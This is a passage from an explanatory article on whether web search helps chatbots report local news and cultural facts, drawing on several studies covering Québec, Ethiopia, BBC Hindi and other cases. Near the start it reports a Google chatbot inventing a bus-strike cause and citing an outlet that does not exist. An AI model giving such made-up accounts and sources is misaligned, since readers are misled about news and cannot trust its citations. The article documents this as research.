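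Naming the place doesn't guarantee accurate news. Journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy spent September 2025 asking seven chatbots for the day's five most important news events in Québec, with a source for each, as Futurism (2026) reported. Roy writes in J-Source that, in one answer, Google's chatbot reported a school bus drivers' strike and cited an outlet that doesn't exist. School transport was disrupted that day, but the cause was a technical problem with electric buses.

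Developers can also restrict an OpenAI search to as many as 100 websites, so an app for Peruvian users could search only Peruvian newspapers. That would bring the domestic share to 100% but exclude foreign reporting, which readers may need most where the government controls much of the press. ChatGPT users can't guarantee which sources a search will use, but OpenAI suggests asking for another search with a specific source or location if a result looks wrong.

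### Whether search makes up for missing local knowledge

A search can supply facts that a model has never stored, which a prompt alone can't do. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with and without Google search on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries. Asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, the model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee club.

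Search raised accuracy on the questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. This gain is not typical, because the overall improvement that Kerche and colleagues report was statistically significant but small.

The team also tried a collection of cultural facts they had assembled themselves. It gave mixed results across three models, partly because it lacked many of the relevant facts. It was also skewed, as about a quarter of the entries in one of its sources were about the United States.

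In another test, the model had to guess a person's nationality from a trait, such as being "a fighter", and the only correct response was to say it was unsure. Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. Many web pages repeat stereotypes, and a model that treats search results as evidence may take those stereotypes for facts.

Search also made no significant difference to the ratings of stories set in the ten countries. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. One reason search did not help is that Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. Search therefore seems more useful for looking up a local fact than for writing with local detail.

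Web search helps much more with current events, because a model's training data can't include yesterday's news. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off, accuracy on their multiple-choice questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The chatbots they tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were newer than those in the Latin American experiment.

Even with search, the chatbots correctly answered only 79% of questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 89% to 91% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions. The Hindi service covers more local stories, which are harder to find, but this explains only part of the gap. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. For example, the BBC's Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered 10–12%, using English sources. Their answer was scored as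 an error because it differed from the article, whichever figure is more accurate.

More than 70% of the errors in that study came from finding the wrong page or no useful page, so better searching would probably help more than better reasoning. The study varied the language but not the user's location, and didn't test whether adding "search in Hindi" to the question would close the gap.

Search can also benefit well-covered countries the most. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims 27 models made about 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Supplying the models with pages from Google raised the effective number of claims per topic from about 940 to about 1,600, but the gain was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries.

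Wright and colleagues suspect that this is because they ran all the searches from the United States. That may well have favoured American topics, but it doesn't obviously explain the gains for Russia or China. The gains were larger for countries whose search results already contained more varied claims (a correlation of 0.73). Changing the location setting can help less when a country has few pages for the search engine to find. Adding search to a request for diversity made the lists of physicists described earlier worse.
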